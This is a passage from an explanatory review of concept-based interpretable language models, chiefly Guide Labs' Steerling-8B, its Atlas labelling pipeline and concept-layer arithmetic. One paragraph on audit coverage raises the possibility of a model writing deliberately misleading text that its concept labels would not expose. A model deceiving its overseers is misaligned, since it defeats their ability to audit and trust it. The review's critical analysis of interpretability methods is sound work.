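Here $C(x_j)_s$ is sense $s$ of token $x_j$, and $\alpha_{sij}$ is the weight of that sense at position $i$. A Transformer computes these non-negative weights from the text, and the output head then turns $o_i$ into logits. Context can therefore change how much a sense counts but not which words it favours. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applies the same sum to Chinese characters.

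Suppose one sense of "nurse" adds 4 to the logit of "she" when its weight is 1. In a sentence where its weight is 0.5, it adds 2. If someone halves the sense vector, it adds 1 in that sentence and half as much as before in any other sentence. The edit doesn't change the weights for a given text, because the network that computes them doesn't use the sense vectors.

Hewitt and colleagues found that sense 10 of many job titles in the Backpack encodes gender stereotypes. To measure bias, they compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" after prompts such as "My CEO said that" and divided the larger by the smaller, so an unbiased model would score 1. The Backpack scored 4.34. Removing sense 10 from the job titles lowered this to 2.88, and choosing the best amount to remove for each job lowered it to 2.16. An ordinary Transformer scored 7.02, and removing a gender direction from its word embeddings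 only lowered this to 6.72. The team also edited the senses of "MacBook" to favour HP instead of Apple. The model then wrote otherwise normal sentences about HP's MacBook, but they showed this on only a few examples.

The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters and was trained on about 50 billion tokens of web text. It predicted web text as well as a Transformer with 124 million parameters (perplexity 20.1 against 20.2). The 46 million extra parameters are for the sense vectors. The Backpack was better at predicting words that depend on distant context (37.5 against 34.9 percent correct) but worse on a grammar test (76.3 against 81.9 percent). Fewer senses would require fewer parameters, but in a smaller model, cutting them from 16 to one raised perplexity from 26.0 to 38.6.

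People have to work out what each sense means from the words whose scores it raises most. Every sense affects the score of every token, so the top few words may not show all of a sense's uses. Senses of word fragments are especially hard to interpret. The weights come from an ordinary Transformer, so a user can see that a sense of "nurse" raised the score of "she", but not why the model gave that sense so much weight. On whether Backpacks are inherently interpretable, Hewitt and colleagues write, "No, but we believe no architecture is." They did not test larger models.

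### Concepts as a training aid

*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2025) introduces CoCoMix, a method for teaching larger new models concepts taken from a small trained model. It uses GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder that splits GPT-2's hidden states into features. For each position in the training text, CoCoMix picks the features that most influence GPT-2's prediction of the correct next token. The new model learns to predict these features from its own hidden state. It then compresses the features it predicts most strongly into one vector and inserts this vector after the current token's hidden state, so that later layers can use both.

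A CoCoMix model with 1.38 billion parameters matched an ordinary one after 21.5 percent fewer training tokens. The inserted vectors double the sequence length in the later layers, so computation did not fall by the same percentage. In a shorter training run, CoCoMix raised average accuracy on five tests from 48.7 to 49.7 percent.

A person can also steer CoCoMix through the predicted features. After the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the", strengthening a feature related to website addresses made the model name Ticketmaster.com. Strengthening the same feature in GPT-2 also produced a web address, which suggests that the feature kept its meaning in CoCoMix. Tack and colleagues give examples of steering but don't report a success rate.

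The concepts in CoCoMix get their meaning from GPT-2's autoencoder, and people name them afterwards. These concepts therefore inherit the instability of autoencoder features. The ordinary hidden states also continue through the model beside the concept vectors, so a prediction doesn't have to depend on the concepts.

ConceptLM, which Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, uses the word "concept" in a different sense from Guide Labs. The model averages the hidden states of each group of four tokens and splits the resulting vector into segments. For each segment, it learns a codebook of 64 typical patterns. It learns to predict the next group's vector as a mixture of these patterns and uses the prediction to help choose the coming tokens. Each pattern gets its meaning only from the groups of tokens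 it represents. It has no name, and the team did not show that people can recognise what it stands for.

ConceptLM improves prediction. Its GPT-2 versions, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the largest ordinary model with 76 percent of the training tokens or 63 percent of the parameters. Liu and colleagues also added the method to Llama 3.1 8B and trained it further on 9.6 billion tokens. Its average score on four benchmarks was then 0.4 points higher than that of the same model without concepts. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model with the same basic design. Neither ConceptLM nor CoCoMix shows that human-readable concepts improve a model, since both are trained to use whatever patterns help prediction.

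### How much the unlabelled part takes over

These models differ in data, size and purpose, so their published scores can't show which way of handling unlabelled information works best. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs under nearly equal conditions. The team trained small language models from scratch on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. One model had only concepts, one had an unrestricted residual, one imitated Steerling-8B, and one used the team's own design, an isolated residual.

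In the isolated design, the concept part learns to predict tokens by itself, and the residual learns to correct what it gets wrong. If $F(c)$ stands for the logits from the concepts, $r$ for the residual's contribution and $y$ for the correct token, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{concepts}} = L\big(F(c),\, y\big), \qquad L_{\text{residual}} = L\big(\text{sg}[F(c)] + r,\, y\big)$$

The symbol sg means that the second loss treats the concept logits as fixed, so it doesn't adjust the concept part. The residual can therefore reuse concept information without discouraging the concept part from learning it.

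The model with only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding any of the residuals closed most of this gap, and the isolated one did best. All four models detected concepts accurately, but changing a concept affected the next token by different amounts. With an unrestricted residual, the effect was about a third of what it was in the model with only concepts. With the isolated residual, it was about twice as large as with the unrestricted one. In Ismail's image generators, by contrast, removing the unlabelled vector made control worse, so the effect of an unlabelled channel seems to depend on how the model is built and trained.

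The imitation of Steerling-8B showed the weakest effect of the four, but Barbiero and colleagues added concepts to its early layers, whereas they edited the concept values in the other three. The same model did well when they measured control over generated text. Suppressing a group of related concepts made the matching words almost disappear, and adding the group made those words about as likely as in the model with only concepts. It is unclear whether the ranking would hold for a model with billions of parameters and tens of thousands of concepts.

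Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of models designed to be interpretable, that researchers have tested most such designs only at small or moderate sizes. Barbiero and colleagues call Steerling-8B the largest concept-based model available. The CB-LLM that Sun and colleagues built on Llama 2 13B has more parameters, but it adds a few concepts to a model that had already learned language without them.

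| Model | From scratch or converted | Source of concepts | Number of concepts | Unlabelled channel | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM, classification | Converted | ChatGPT's proposals for each class | 208–476 per dataset | None | 2 billion |
| CB-LLM, generation | Converted | Dataset classes; request and reply types in the chatbot | 2–14 | Neurons with adversarial training | 13 billion |
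| CB-pLM | From scratch | Protein databases and calculated properties | 718 | One vector per position, with an overlap penalty | 3 billion |
| Backpack | From scratch | Learned without labels, named afterwards | 16 senses for each of 50,257 tokens | None, but an ordinary Transformer sets the weights | 170 million |
| CoCoMix | From scratch, using a finished GPT-2 | GPT-2's autoencoder features | More than 23,000 | Ordinary hidden states | 1.38 billion |
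| ConceptLM | Both | Learned codes without names | 64 codes per segment | Ordinary hidden states | 1.5 billion from scratch, 8 billion converted |
| Steerling-8B | From scratch | Labels fixed before training, plus discovered concepts | 33,732 named and 101,196 discovered | Discovered concepts and a residual | 8 billion |

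## Building a vocabulary of concepts and labelling the training text

To train a model on named concepts, developers need a list of concepts and text labelled with them. Sun and colleagues needed at most 476 concepts per dataset because each of their classifiers had one narrow task, such as sorting restaurant reviews. Steerling-8B had to learn from web pages, research papers, code and mathematics, and Guide Labs found no existing list that covered all of these. One earlier list had 40,000 entries, but they were single common words, so it left out ideas like ranked-choice ballot counting. Guide Labs also rejected features from sparse autoencoders because people may not recognise them as ideas.

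The company therefore built Atlas, a pipeline that derives concepts from the training text. Madsen and colleagues describe how a language model writes free-form tags for a sample of the text and software groups the tags into concepts. A much smaller model then learns to recognise the concepts and labels the rest of the text.

### From text to tags

The sample contained 6.6 million documents, with roughly equal numbers of web pages, academic texts, mathematical texts, code files and other types. Guide Labs cut them into 44 million chunks by joining sentences until each chunk reached 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code, where a single idea often takes more space. It tagged chunks because language models tend to sum up a long document in a few general terms and miss the ideas in individual passages, although tagging whole documents would have taken less computation.

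Guide Labs tagged the chunks with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open-weight language model with 24 billion parameters. The model filled in a form for each chunk. The form for web pages has fields for the main topic, purpose, tone and minor topics, while the one for mathematics also covers proof technique and difficulty. Guide Labs chose Mistral for its reliability. Some smaller models got stuck in loops or filled in the wrong number of fields, and an error rate of 1 percent would have ruined the tags of about 440,000 chunks.

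*Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) follows one passage through the pipeline. The passage retells a Mesopotamian myth in which the farmer Enkimdu and the god Dumuzi both want to marry the goddess Inanna, and they quarrel. Mistral entered "mythology" as the main topic, followed by the narrower "mesopotamian-mythology". It listed "mythological-summary" among the purposes and "character-conflicts" among the minor topics.

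Mistral wrote 10 to 15 tags for the average chunk and about 500 million in total. Of these, 14 million were distinct, and only about 1 million of those occurred more than 15 times. Many distinct tags meant nearly the same thing. Guide Labs accepted these near-duplicates because it could merge them later but could not recover an idea that Mistral had missed.

### From tags to concepts

An embedding model turned each of the 14 million tags into a list of 768 numbers, so that tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", received similar lists. The k-means algorithm then grouped the tags into clusters. It places a chosen number of centres among the tags, assigns each tag to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tags, and repeats the last two steps. Too few centres put unrelated ideas in the same cluster, and too many split one idea across several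 clusters. Guide Labs tried between 100 and 100,000 centres and chose 80,000, because the clusters had stopped becoming more coherent by that point.

Some clusters contained tags that only looked alike, such as "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar". To find these clusters, Guide Labs had Mistral rate the coherence of small sets of tags from every cluster from 1 to 10. A cluster passed if the tags near its centre scored at least 9, randomly chosen tags at least 8, and the tags farthest from the centre at least 7. Of the 80,000 clusters, 62,557 passed.

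Mistral then read 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster and wrote a label of up to six words and a one-sentence description for each cluster. Many of these concepts still overlapped, so Guide Labs compared the embeddings of their labels and descriptions, grouped the most similar concepts, and had a language model write a new label for each group. The first round left about 39,000 concepts, and further rounds with looser criteria reduced them to about 33,600.

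Merging also discards distinctions. In one illustration from Madsen and colleagues, "Machine Learning Foundations" and "Applied Machine Learning" become "Machine Learning Methods & Applications", so a model trained on the merged concept no longer gets a label that separates theory from practice.

The passage about Enkimdu shows how much detail can disappear on the way from tags to concepts:

| Tag | Concept |
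|---|---|
| mythology | Mythological narratives |
| mesopotamian-mythology | Ancient Mesopotamian studies |
| god-relationships | Divine being classifications |
| goddess-suitors | Divine Feminine Figures |
| character-conflicts | Interpersonal disputes |

The concepts preserve the general subject but little of the story. The tag "Goddess-suitors" fit a tale about two rivals for a bride, but it ended up in "Divine Feminine Figures", which is about the attributes and symbolism of goddesses. None of these five concepts covers marriage or farming, although the passage involves both.

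All but 126 of the 33,732 named concepts came from clustering. The others came from fixed lists that Guide Labs drew up: about 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups, and 8 categories relevant to alignment (the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend). Mistral chose whichever items on these lists applied to a chunk.

### Labelling the whole corpus

The full corpus had 1.5 trillion tokens in about 11 billion chunks, 250 times as many as Mistral had tagged. To label them, Guide Labs trained a concept annotator based on an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters, a fortieth of Mistral's size.

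Guide Labs trained the annotator on chunks that Mistral had already tagged. Each chunk is labelled with the concepts its tags belong to, so a chunk tagged "goddess-suitors" counts as an example of "Divine Feminine Figures". A random sample would have contained very few examples of rare concepts, so Guide Labs favoured those concepts when it picked 2.9 million chunks. It used about 2.3 million of them for training and kept the other 597,000 for testing.

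For the concepts that came from clustering, the annotator turns a chunk $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$ and compares it with a learned list $v_c$ for each concept $c$:

$$s_c(x) = e(x)^\top v_c$$

A language model's output head scores tokens with the same multiply-and-add operation. The chunk receives the concepts whose scores exceed a threshold, up to a maximum number. Three small classifiers assign the tones, demographic references and alignment categories.

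### What a missing label means

Atlas labels are positive-only, meaning that they record ideas Mistral found in a chunk but not ideas the chunk lacked. A missing label can mean either that the concept is absent or that Mistral didn't mention it. Recording absences as well would have required checking every concept against every chunk in the annotator's training data, which would have taken about 78 billion yes-or-no judgments.

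This makes the annotator hard to grade. If it correctly detects marriage in the Enkimdu passage but Mistral wrote no tag for marriage, an ordinary accuracy score counts the detection as a mistake. Training has the same problem, so Guide Labs used one loss that uses only the labels present and a second that discourages overconfident predictions of unlabelled concepts without treating every such prediction as an error.

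*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) says that a missing label means "unknown" rather than "negative", but the loss it gives for training Steerling-8B treats every missing label as a negative. Whenever the annotator misses a concept, this loss pushes Steerling-8B to miss it too. The annotator's limit on labels per chunk probably adds to these omissions, since a chunk may contain more concepts than the limit allows.

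The labels also apply to whole chunks, so they don't show which words a concept comes from. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a sentence about a woman who stops for ice cream after a day of shopping has the labels "Female", "Shopping" and "Dessert", but "Dessert" isn't attached to the words about ice cream. Labelling each token separately would have required about 136 times as many decisions.

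Steerling-8B has to learn where in a chunk each labelled concept occurs, because its training only requires it to detect the concept somewhere in the chunk. In the example sentence, detecting "Dessert" at the word "shopping" would meet that requirement equally well. Other chunks mention desserts without shopping, so over many examples the model can learn which words matter. But chunk labels give a model little help in telling apart concepts that nearly always occur together. Monson (2026) reports in *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* that in a public dataset Guide Labs labelled with a later version of Atlas, 76 percent of chunks have both "Informational" and "matter-of-fact" as labels.

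### How well the labels fit the text

Guide Labs used Mistral again to judge the results. Mistral received a chunk with a tag or concept and rated how strongly the chunk expressed it. A score of 5 means the concept is central to the text, 3 means it is moderately present, 2 means the connection is weak or tangential, and 1 means it is absent. Guide Labs counts any score of at least 2 as a success.

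| What the judge rated | Ratings | Average score | Ratings of at least 2 | Chunks averaging at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Concepts inherited from the tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| Concepts predicted by the annotator | 4.93 million | 2.94 | Not reported | 95.5% |

Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's labels, which scored lowest, with an average just short of "moderately present". The 95.5 percent success rate is also more lenient than it looks, because it uses each chunk's average score. A chunk passes even if half its labels are absent from the text, as long as the other half score 3. Monson and colleagues had earlier reported a success rate of about 97 percent and scores mostly between 3.5 and 4.3, but they measured these on the chunks the annotator had trained on.

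The labels that the annotator assigns most often tend to fit less well than the others, so its errors don't seem to be concentrated in rare concepts. The average score is about 3.3 when each concept counts equally, but 2.94 when each label counts equally, which gives frequent concepts more weight.

One weakness of the evaluation is that the same model, Mistral, wrote the tags, decided which clusters were coherent, named them and judged the results. If it misinterprets a technical term, it may choose the wrong tag and later rate that tag as correct. Mistral also judged whether the tokens promoted by each of Steerling-8B's named concepts match that concept's label. The instructions for that test call the labels "human-assigned", although a language model wrote nearly all of them.

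People checked some of the judge's work by rating tags and concepts for samples of 50 chunks. Their scores were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, which is evidence against the suspicion that Mistral scored its own output too highly. For the annotator's predictions, however, Madsen and colleagues report only Mistral's scores.

The people and the judge rated only the labels a chunk had, not the ones Atlas had missed, so a chunk with two accurate labels and ten missing ones would have scored very well.

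### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can invent a convincing name for a cluster that has no real theme, and then approve the name when asked to judge it. Guide Labs acknowledges this and ran a separate study with human participants. For each concept, it listed the words that are unusually common in the chunks with that label. The measure is called lift:

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

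Here $P(w \mid c)$ is how often word $w$ appears in chunks labelled with concept $c$, and $P(w)$ is how often it appears in all chunks. If "orbit" has a frequency of 0.2 percent in chunks labelled with a concept and 0.002 percent overall, its lift is 100.

Nine annotators looked at such lists for 100 concepts without seeing the Atlas labels. They named each list they saw and rated from 1 to 5 whether its words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52. Annotators judged the concept recognisable in 55 percent of responses, borderline in 27 percent, and incoherent or noisy in 17 percent. Agreement was moderate, and all annotators gave the same verdict on coherence for 53 percent of the concepts.

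These percentages can't be applied directly to the whole vocabulary, because Guide Labs drew ten concepts from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest combined. Science therefore made up a tenth of the sample but 38 percent of the vocabulary. Scientific concepts may be harder for non-specialists to recognise, and Guide Labs notes that not every annotator had the expertise that some concepts require.

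Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts. They did not know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. The Atlas labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, and the human-written names averaged 3.50. As a control, Guide Labs included the names of related but wrong concepts. Names of concepts with the most similar embeddings averaged 2.72, and names of concepts from a neighbouring place in the subject classification averaged 2.08. An Atlas label had a 62 percent chance of being rated higher than a human-written name for the same concept.

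The low scores for wrong names show that the annotators were not approving everything that sounded plausible. The Atlas labels' lead over human names is less impressive, because Mistral had written them from each cluster's tags, while the people had seen only the word lists. Still, the annotators judged all names against the word lists, which should have favoured the human names. The Atlas labels' lead was also smaller for lists that people had found incoherent (0.22 points) than for clearer ones (just over 0.5). If Mistral had been making up attractive names regardless of the evidence, the lead should have been about the same for both.

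The 34 concepts make up about 0.1% of the vocabulary, and Guide Labs agrees that the study does not validate each concept. The study also compares concept names with typical words, so it cannot show whether the annotator assigns a well-named concept to the wrong chunks.

### What the vocabulary covers and misses

Guide Labs sorted the concepts using the US Library of Congress classification system. Science accounts for 38 percent, technology and the social sciences for 15 percent each, and medicine for 8 percent. Algebra, geometry and mathematical analysis alone have more than 3,700 concepts. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) wrongly describes all 33,732 concepts as medical.

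Guide Labs says these proportions mirror the training corpus and were not an editorial decision. But it chose to draw the concepts from a sample with roughly equal numbers of documents of each type. A sample with more web pages and fewer scientific papers would probably have produced more concepts from everyday life.

The eight alignment categories are very few for a model whose makers want people to audit it. Other concepts may cover deception or manipulation as topics, since the corpus surely includes texts about fraud and propaganda. But an auditor mostly wants to know whether the model itself is being deceptive, and a text about deception is often honest.

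Atlas can hardly supply labels for that, because it records what a reader would notice in a short passage. A false medical claim and a true one can have the same topic, tone and apparent purpose. Mistral filled in a field for purpose, but a text written to mislead may look educational and would then get the same tags as an honest one. When the model writes such a text, concepts learned from these tags might correctly identify its subject and style without revealing any intention to mislead.

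Reasoning is similar. Since the form for mathematics includes proof techniques, the vocabulary may well have concepts for particular kinds of proof. These would show that a text presents such a proof, but not how the model arrived at it. Chunk size also limits what the tagger can notice. If a report's conclusion contradicts its introduction 20 pages earlier, the tagger can't detect the contradiction because the two passages are in different chunks.

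Some other gaps in the vocabulary are easier to fill. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists some of the model's discovered concepts, including British spelling, typing errors and the difference between digits and spelled-out numbers. A tagger asked about topics and tone would rarely mention these, but they evidently help the model predict text. They are also easy to recognise from the words involved. An intention or a reasoning step may have no characteristic words, so people could overlook it among the discovered concepts even if the model had learned it.

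## How the concept layer splits a prediction into parts

The 32 layers that run before Steerling-8B's concept layer produce the hidden states it works on. Engineers call these layers the backbone.

### Filling in blanks, block by block

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write from left to right. Steerling-8B, which fills in blanks, is a masked diffusion model. During training, Guide Labs replaced a random share of the tokens (between 5 and 95 percent) with a special blank token, and the model learned to restore the originals. If $M$ is the set of blanked positions, $x^i$ the original token at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}$ the text with its blanks, the loss is

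$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x^i \mid \tilde{x})$$

A blank adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave the correct token a 90 percent probability, and 2.3 if the probability was 10 percent. To write new text, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. According to Guide Labs' software page, it begins with the positions where it is most confident.

In a standard diffusion model, every position uses information from every other position. Filling in one blank therefore changes the lists of numbers at all positions, and the model has to recompute the whole text in each round. In an autoregressive model, earlier positions never use information from later ones, so the model can store its intermediate results for the text so far and reuse them for each new token. This caching makes generating text much faster.

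Steerling-8B's backbone uses causal diffusion, a design that allows caching without giving up the blanks. It divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens. Position $i$ can use information from position $j$ if $j$ is in the same block or an earlier one:

$$\lceil j/64 \rceil \le \lceil i/64 \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Position 100, for example, is in the second block, so it can use only positions 1 to 128. Later text can't change a finished block's intermediate results, so the model stores them and recomputes only the 64 positions of the block it is working on.

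An older design, block diffusion, uses the same pattern but takes about twice as much compute to train, because it processes two copies of each training text, one with blanks and one without. The clean copy lets the model always predict from complete earlier blocks. Guide Labs dropped that copy, so the earlier blocks usually contain blanks during training but are complete when the model generates text. This mismatch seems to do little harm. Ismail and Adebayo (2025), in *Causal Diffusion Language Models*, trained a model of each type with 246 million parameters and found very similar accuracy after the same number of tokens.

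Guide Labs also compared blocks of 32 and 64 tokens in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The larger blocks lowered the loss and did not change the interpretability measures.

### Why Guide Labs chose diffusion

Choosing causal diffusion over an autoregressive design lowered accuracy somewhat. Ismail and Adebayo trained an autoregressive model, a standard diffusion model and a causal diffusion model, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on 150 billion tokens. On five benchmarks, the autoregressive model had the highest average accuracy for a given amount of training text. The causal diffusion model came second, closer to the autoregressive model than to the standard diffusion model. They fitted curves to the results and estimated that ten times as much computation would cut the error rate by about 16 percent for the autoregressive design, 15 percent for causal diffusion and 8 percent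 for standard diffusion.

Madsen and colleagues give three reasons for accepting this drawback. First, the validity of prompt attributions depends on training with blanks. Second, filling in several positions per round suits concepts such as regret or politeness, which usually take a phrase to express. Third, the model can fill in a block in any order, so it can select where in the block to express a concept that a user has strengthened.

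The argument from the blank token is the strongest of these, although Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that trained models to handle blanks through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The argument about phrases is weaker, because Sun and colleagues usually succeeded in steering Llama models, which are autoregressive. A diffusion model also scores each blank separately within a round, so if it fills in both blanks of a city's name at once, it might combine "Los Angeles" and "New York" into "Los York". Filling in the positions where the model is most confident first reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

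The concept layer works with either kind of backbone, because an autoregressive model also produces one hidden state per position. Ismail and colleagues added it to both kinds in 2025, and Madsen and colleagues later did the same at several model sizes.

### From a hidden state to a sum

An ordinary model sends the hidden state $h$ straight to the output head. In Steerling-8B, $h$ first goes through two small networks, one for the named concepts and one for the discovered concepts. These networks, also called heads, give every concept a score. A function called the sigmoid, written $\sigma$, then turns each score into an activation between 0 and 1:

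$$k = \sigma(f(h)), \qquad u = \sigma(g(h)), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $f$ is the head for named concepts and $g$ is the head for discovered ones. The sigmoid turns a score of 1.39 into an activation of 0.8, and a score of −2.2 into 0.1. It treats each concept separately, so "finance" and "formal tone" can both be close to 1 at the same position, whereas the softmax over tokens produces probabilities that sum to 1.

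Each concept also has a learned vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as the hidden state. The layer multiplies each vector by the concept's activation and adds up the results. If $K_i$ is the vector of named concept $i$ and $U_j$ that of discovered concept $j$, the two sums are

$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever these sums leave over, and the output head receives all three parts:

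$$\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}, \qquad \bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Sun and colleagues' text-generation models are simpler because the output head has a direct weight for each pair of concept and token. That is practical with 14 concepts, but with Steerling-8B's 134,928 concepts and 100,281 tokens it would take 13.5 billion weights, more than the whole model has. Steerling-8B instead gives each concept a vector in the same format as the hidden state, so it can use its existing output head for all of them.

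Because activations can't be negative, a concept always pushes a given token's score in the same direction. If "finance" raises the score of "loan" in one text, it can't lower that score in another. A concept with an activation of zero contributes nothing, so in Steerling-8B any information in the absence of a concept has to come from other concepts or the residual. In Ismail's earlier image generators, "not smiling" had its own vector and could shape the picture directly.

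### Why the split is not unique

A hidden state can be divided among concepts in more than one way, even though the three parts always add up correctly. Suppose hidden states had two numbers, and the concept vectors were (1, 0) for "finance", (0, 1) for "law" and (1, 1) for "contracts". The hidden state (1, 1) could be "finance" plus "law", or "contracts" alone. Both divisions are exact and lead to the same prediction.

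Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts in a space of 4,096 numbers, so many different sums of concept vectors can give the same result. Each concept has its own vector, which makes that vector easy to find, but the vectors still overlap, although Madsen and colleagues write that this design avoids the problem of overlapping patterns. The activations from the two heads determine which sum the layer reports, so the split depends on how well those heads learned to recognise concepts during training.

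### Making room for the discovered concepts

The 101,196 discovered concepts would need about 414 million numbers if the model stored a full vector for each. Guide Labs instead builds all of these vectors from 256 shared patterns. In matrix form, with one row per concept,

$$U = AB$$

where $B$ holds the 256 patterns, each 4,096 numbers long, and $A$ holds 256 mixing weights for each concept. Together they take about 27 million numbers, roughly a fifteenth as many. This technique is called low-rank factorisation.

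The saving limits what the discovered concepts can express, because each of them, and any sum of them, is a mixture of the same 256 patterns. They are therefore much less independent than you would expect from their number. If the named concepts leave over something that no mixture of the patterns can reproduce, it ends up in the residual.

A test by Madsen and colleagues on a smaller model fits this account. Coverage was about 90 percent with full vectors for the discovered concepts and about 80 percent with factorised vectors. Predictions were equally good with both, so Guide Labs chose the factorised vectors, which need fewer computing resources.

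In the last stage of training, Guide Labs also limited the sums at each position to the 32 named and 128 discovered concepts with the highest activations, so a person inspecting a prediction has at most 160 concepts to look at. (For the earlier stage, Madsen and colleagues report a limit of 16 named concepts in one place and no limit in another.) The model loses no information through this limit, because the residual picks up whatever the excluded concepts would have contributed.

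### One logit, worked through

The output head multiplies $\bar{h}$ by a token's row $W_y$. Because this step is linear, it can be applied to each part separately:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i^\top W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j^\top W_y) + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

The product $K_i^\top W_y$ is how much concept $i$ would add to the logit of token $y$ at full activation. It is the same in every text because the concept's vector and the token's row are fixed after training, and only the activation depends on the context.

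Suppose the text so far is "The bank approved the", the candidate is "loan" and, for simplicity, only three concepts are active. The named concept "finance" has an activation of 0.8 and would add 2.5 to the logit at full activation, so it contributes 2.0. "Cooking" has an activation of 0.1 and an effect of −1.0, so it contributes −0.1. A discovered concept has an activation of 0.5 and an effect of 1.2, so it contributes 0.6. The residual contributes 0.3. The logit for "loan" is the sum of these contributions, 2.8.

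This shows what raised the score of "loan", but not why the model ranked "loan" above another word. Suppose "mortgage" has a logit of 1.8, and "finance" also contributes 2.0 to it. Between these two words, "loan" has a probability of 73 percent. Without "finance", the logits would be 0.8 and −0.2, and the probability would still be 73 percent. The concept raised both words relative to unrelated ones such as "recipe", but did not affect the choice between them. Explaining that choice requires comparing the contributions to both logits.

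For longer passages, Steerling-8B adds up a concept's contributions over all the tokens. Here too, opposite effects can cancel. If a concept adds 1 to the logit of one word and subtracts 1 from the logit of the next, its total is zero, although it affected both.

### What happens when a concept is removed

Deleting the contribution of "finance" and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the logit of "loan" from 2.8 to 0.8. This result requires the residual to stay fixed. The layer calculates the residual by subtracting the concepts from the hidden state, so if the software recalculates it after the deletion, the residual grows by exactly the amount deleted.

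| Part | Original | "Finance" removed, residual kept | "Finance" removed, residual recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Finance" | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Cooking" | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Discovered concept | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Residual | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Logit of "loan" | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

This follows directly from the definitions. Substituting the formula for $\varepsilon$ into the one for $\bar{h}$ gives

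$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + (h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}) = h$$

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this identity in an appendix. Because of the identity, an edit in the concept layer works only if the residual keeps its value from before the edit.

The residual also hides errors in the concept activations. Suppose the head for named concepts had given "finance" an activation of 0.2 instead of 0.8. "Finance" would then contribute 0.5, the residual would contribute 1.8, and the logit would still be 2.8. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that the activations are right. This is why Guide Labs dropped parts of the residual during training.

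An earlier version of the layer, which Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025, had no residual. It sent only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$ to the output head, so a wrong activation could directly change the prediction. Guide Labs kept the residual in Steerling-8B because small models predicted clearly worse without it. Madsen and colleagues' description of the architecture as forcing every prediction through concepts is therefore true only if the residual counts as part of the concept representation. In Koh and colleagues' knee model, by contrast, the final step receives only the ten values.

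### Reading a concept from the words it promotes

A concept's vector has the same format as a hidden state, so the output head can score tokens for the concept alone. Multiplying the vector by each row of the head gives one score per token, and the highest-scoring tokens are those the concept promotes most. This is called vocabulary projection. Hewitt and colleagues interpret the sense vectors of their Backpack model in the same way.

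The top tokens that Madsen and colleagues show for a concept about academic and commercial publishing include "ISBN", "Publisher", "978" (the usual first digits of an ISBN), "Press" and "Penguin". They also include "engage", which has no obvious connection to publishing. The bottom tokens, whose scores the concept lowers, include "problem", "breakpoints" and some fragments of computer code.

Discovered concepts have no labels, so Guide Labs uses projection to work out what they represent. This suits concepts with characteristic words or spellings. A concept such as sarcasm is harder to recognise this way, because sarcastic writers mostly use the same words as everyone else.

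The projection exactly describes a concept's direct effect on the logits, but it doesn't show when the concept becomes active. The head that detects named concepts has its own weights, separate from the vectors $K_i$, so a concept could promote publishing words and still activate on recipes. Detection therefore needs its own test. Guide Labs reports a detection AUC of 96.2 percent, which means that, given one text with a concept and one without it, the model scores the first higher for that concept about 96 percent of the time.

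The LLM judge rates how well the top tokens from this projection match their concept's label. Guide Labs calls the average rating over a random sample of named concepts "known concept alignment". A 5 means that most tokens are directly related to the concept, a 4 that they mostly fit with some noise, and a 3 that many are off-topic. Steerling-8B averages 3.77, a little below "mostly fit".

An average can hide large differences between concepts. A score of 3.77 could mean that nearly all concepts fit fairly well, or that 69 percent of them scored 5 and the rest scored 1. Anyone relying on a particular concept should look at its token list.

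Madsen and colleagues emphasise that no training objective directly rewards this match. The model learns from the labels when a concept is present, while the prediction loss adjusts the concept's vector to help predict the words in texts where the concept is present. Vectors that promote fitting words are a by-product of these two processes. This counts in the design's favour, but it fully applies only to the first stage of training. In the last stage, Guide Labs also trained the model to respond to steering, partly by rewarding it for giving a concept's typical words a higher probability. The score rose only from 3.73 to 3.77 in that stage, so most of the match was already there.

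### Measuring how much the concepts contribute

A good match between labels and tokens would mean little if the residual did most of the work. The coverage score tests for this. Madsen and colleagues call it concept contribution. If the named concepts together add $N_y$ to the logit of token $y$, the discovered concepts add $D_y$ and the residual adds $R_y$, the score is

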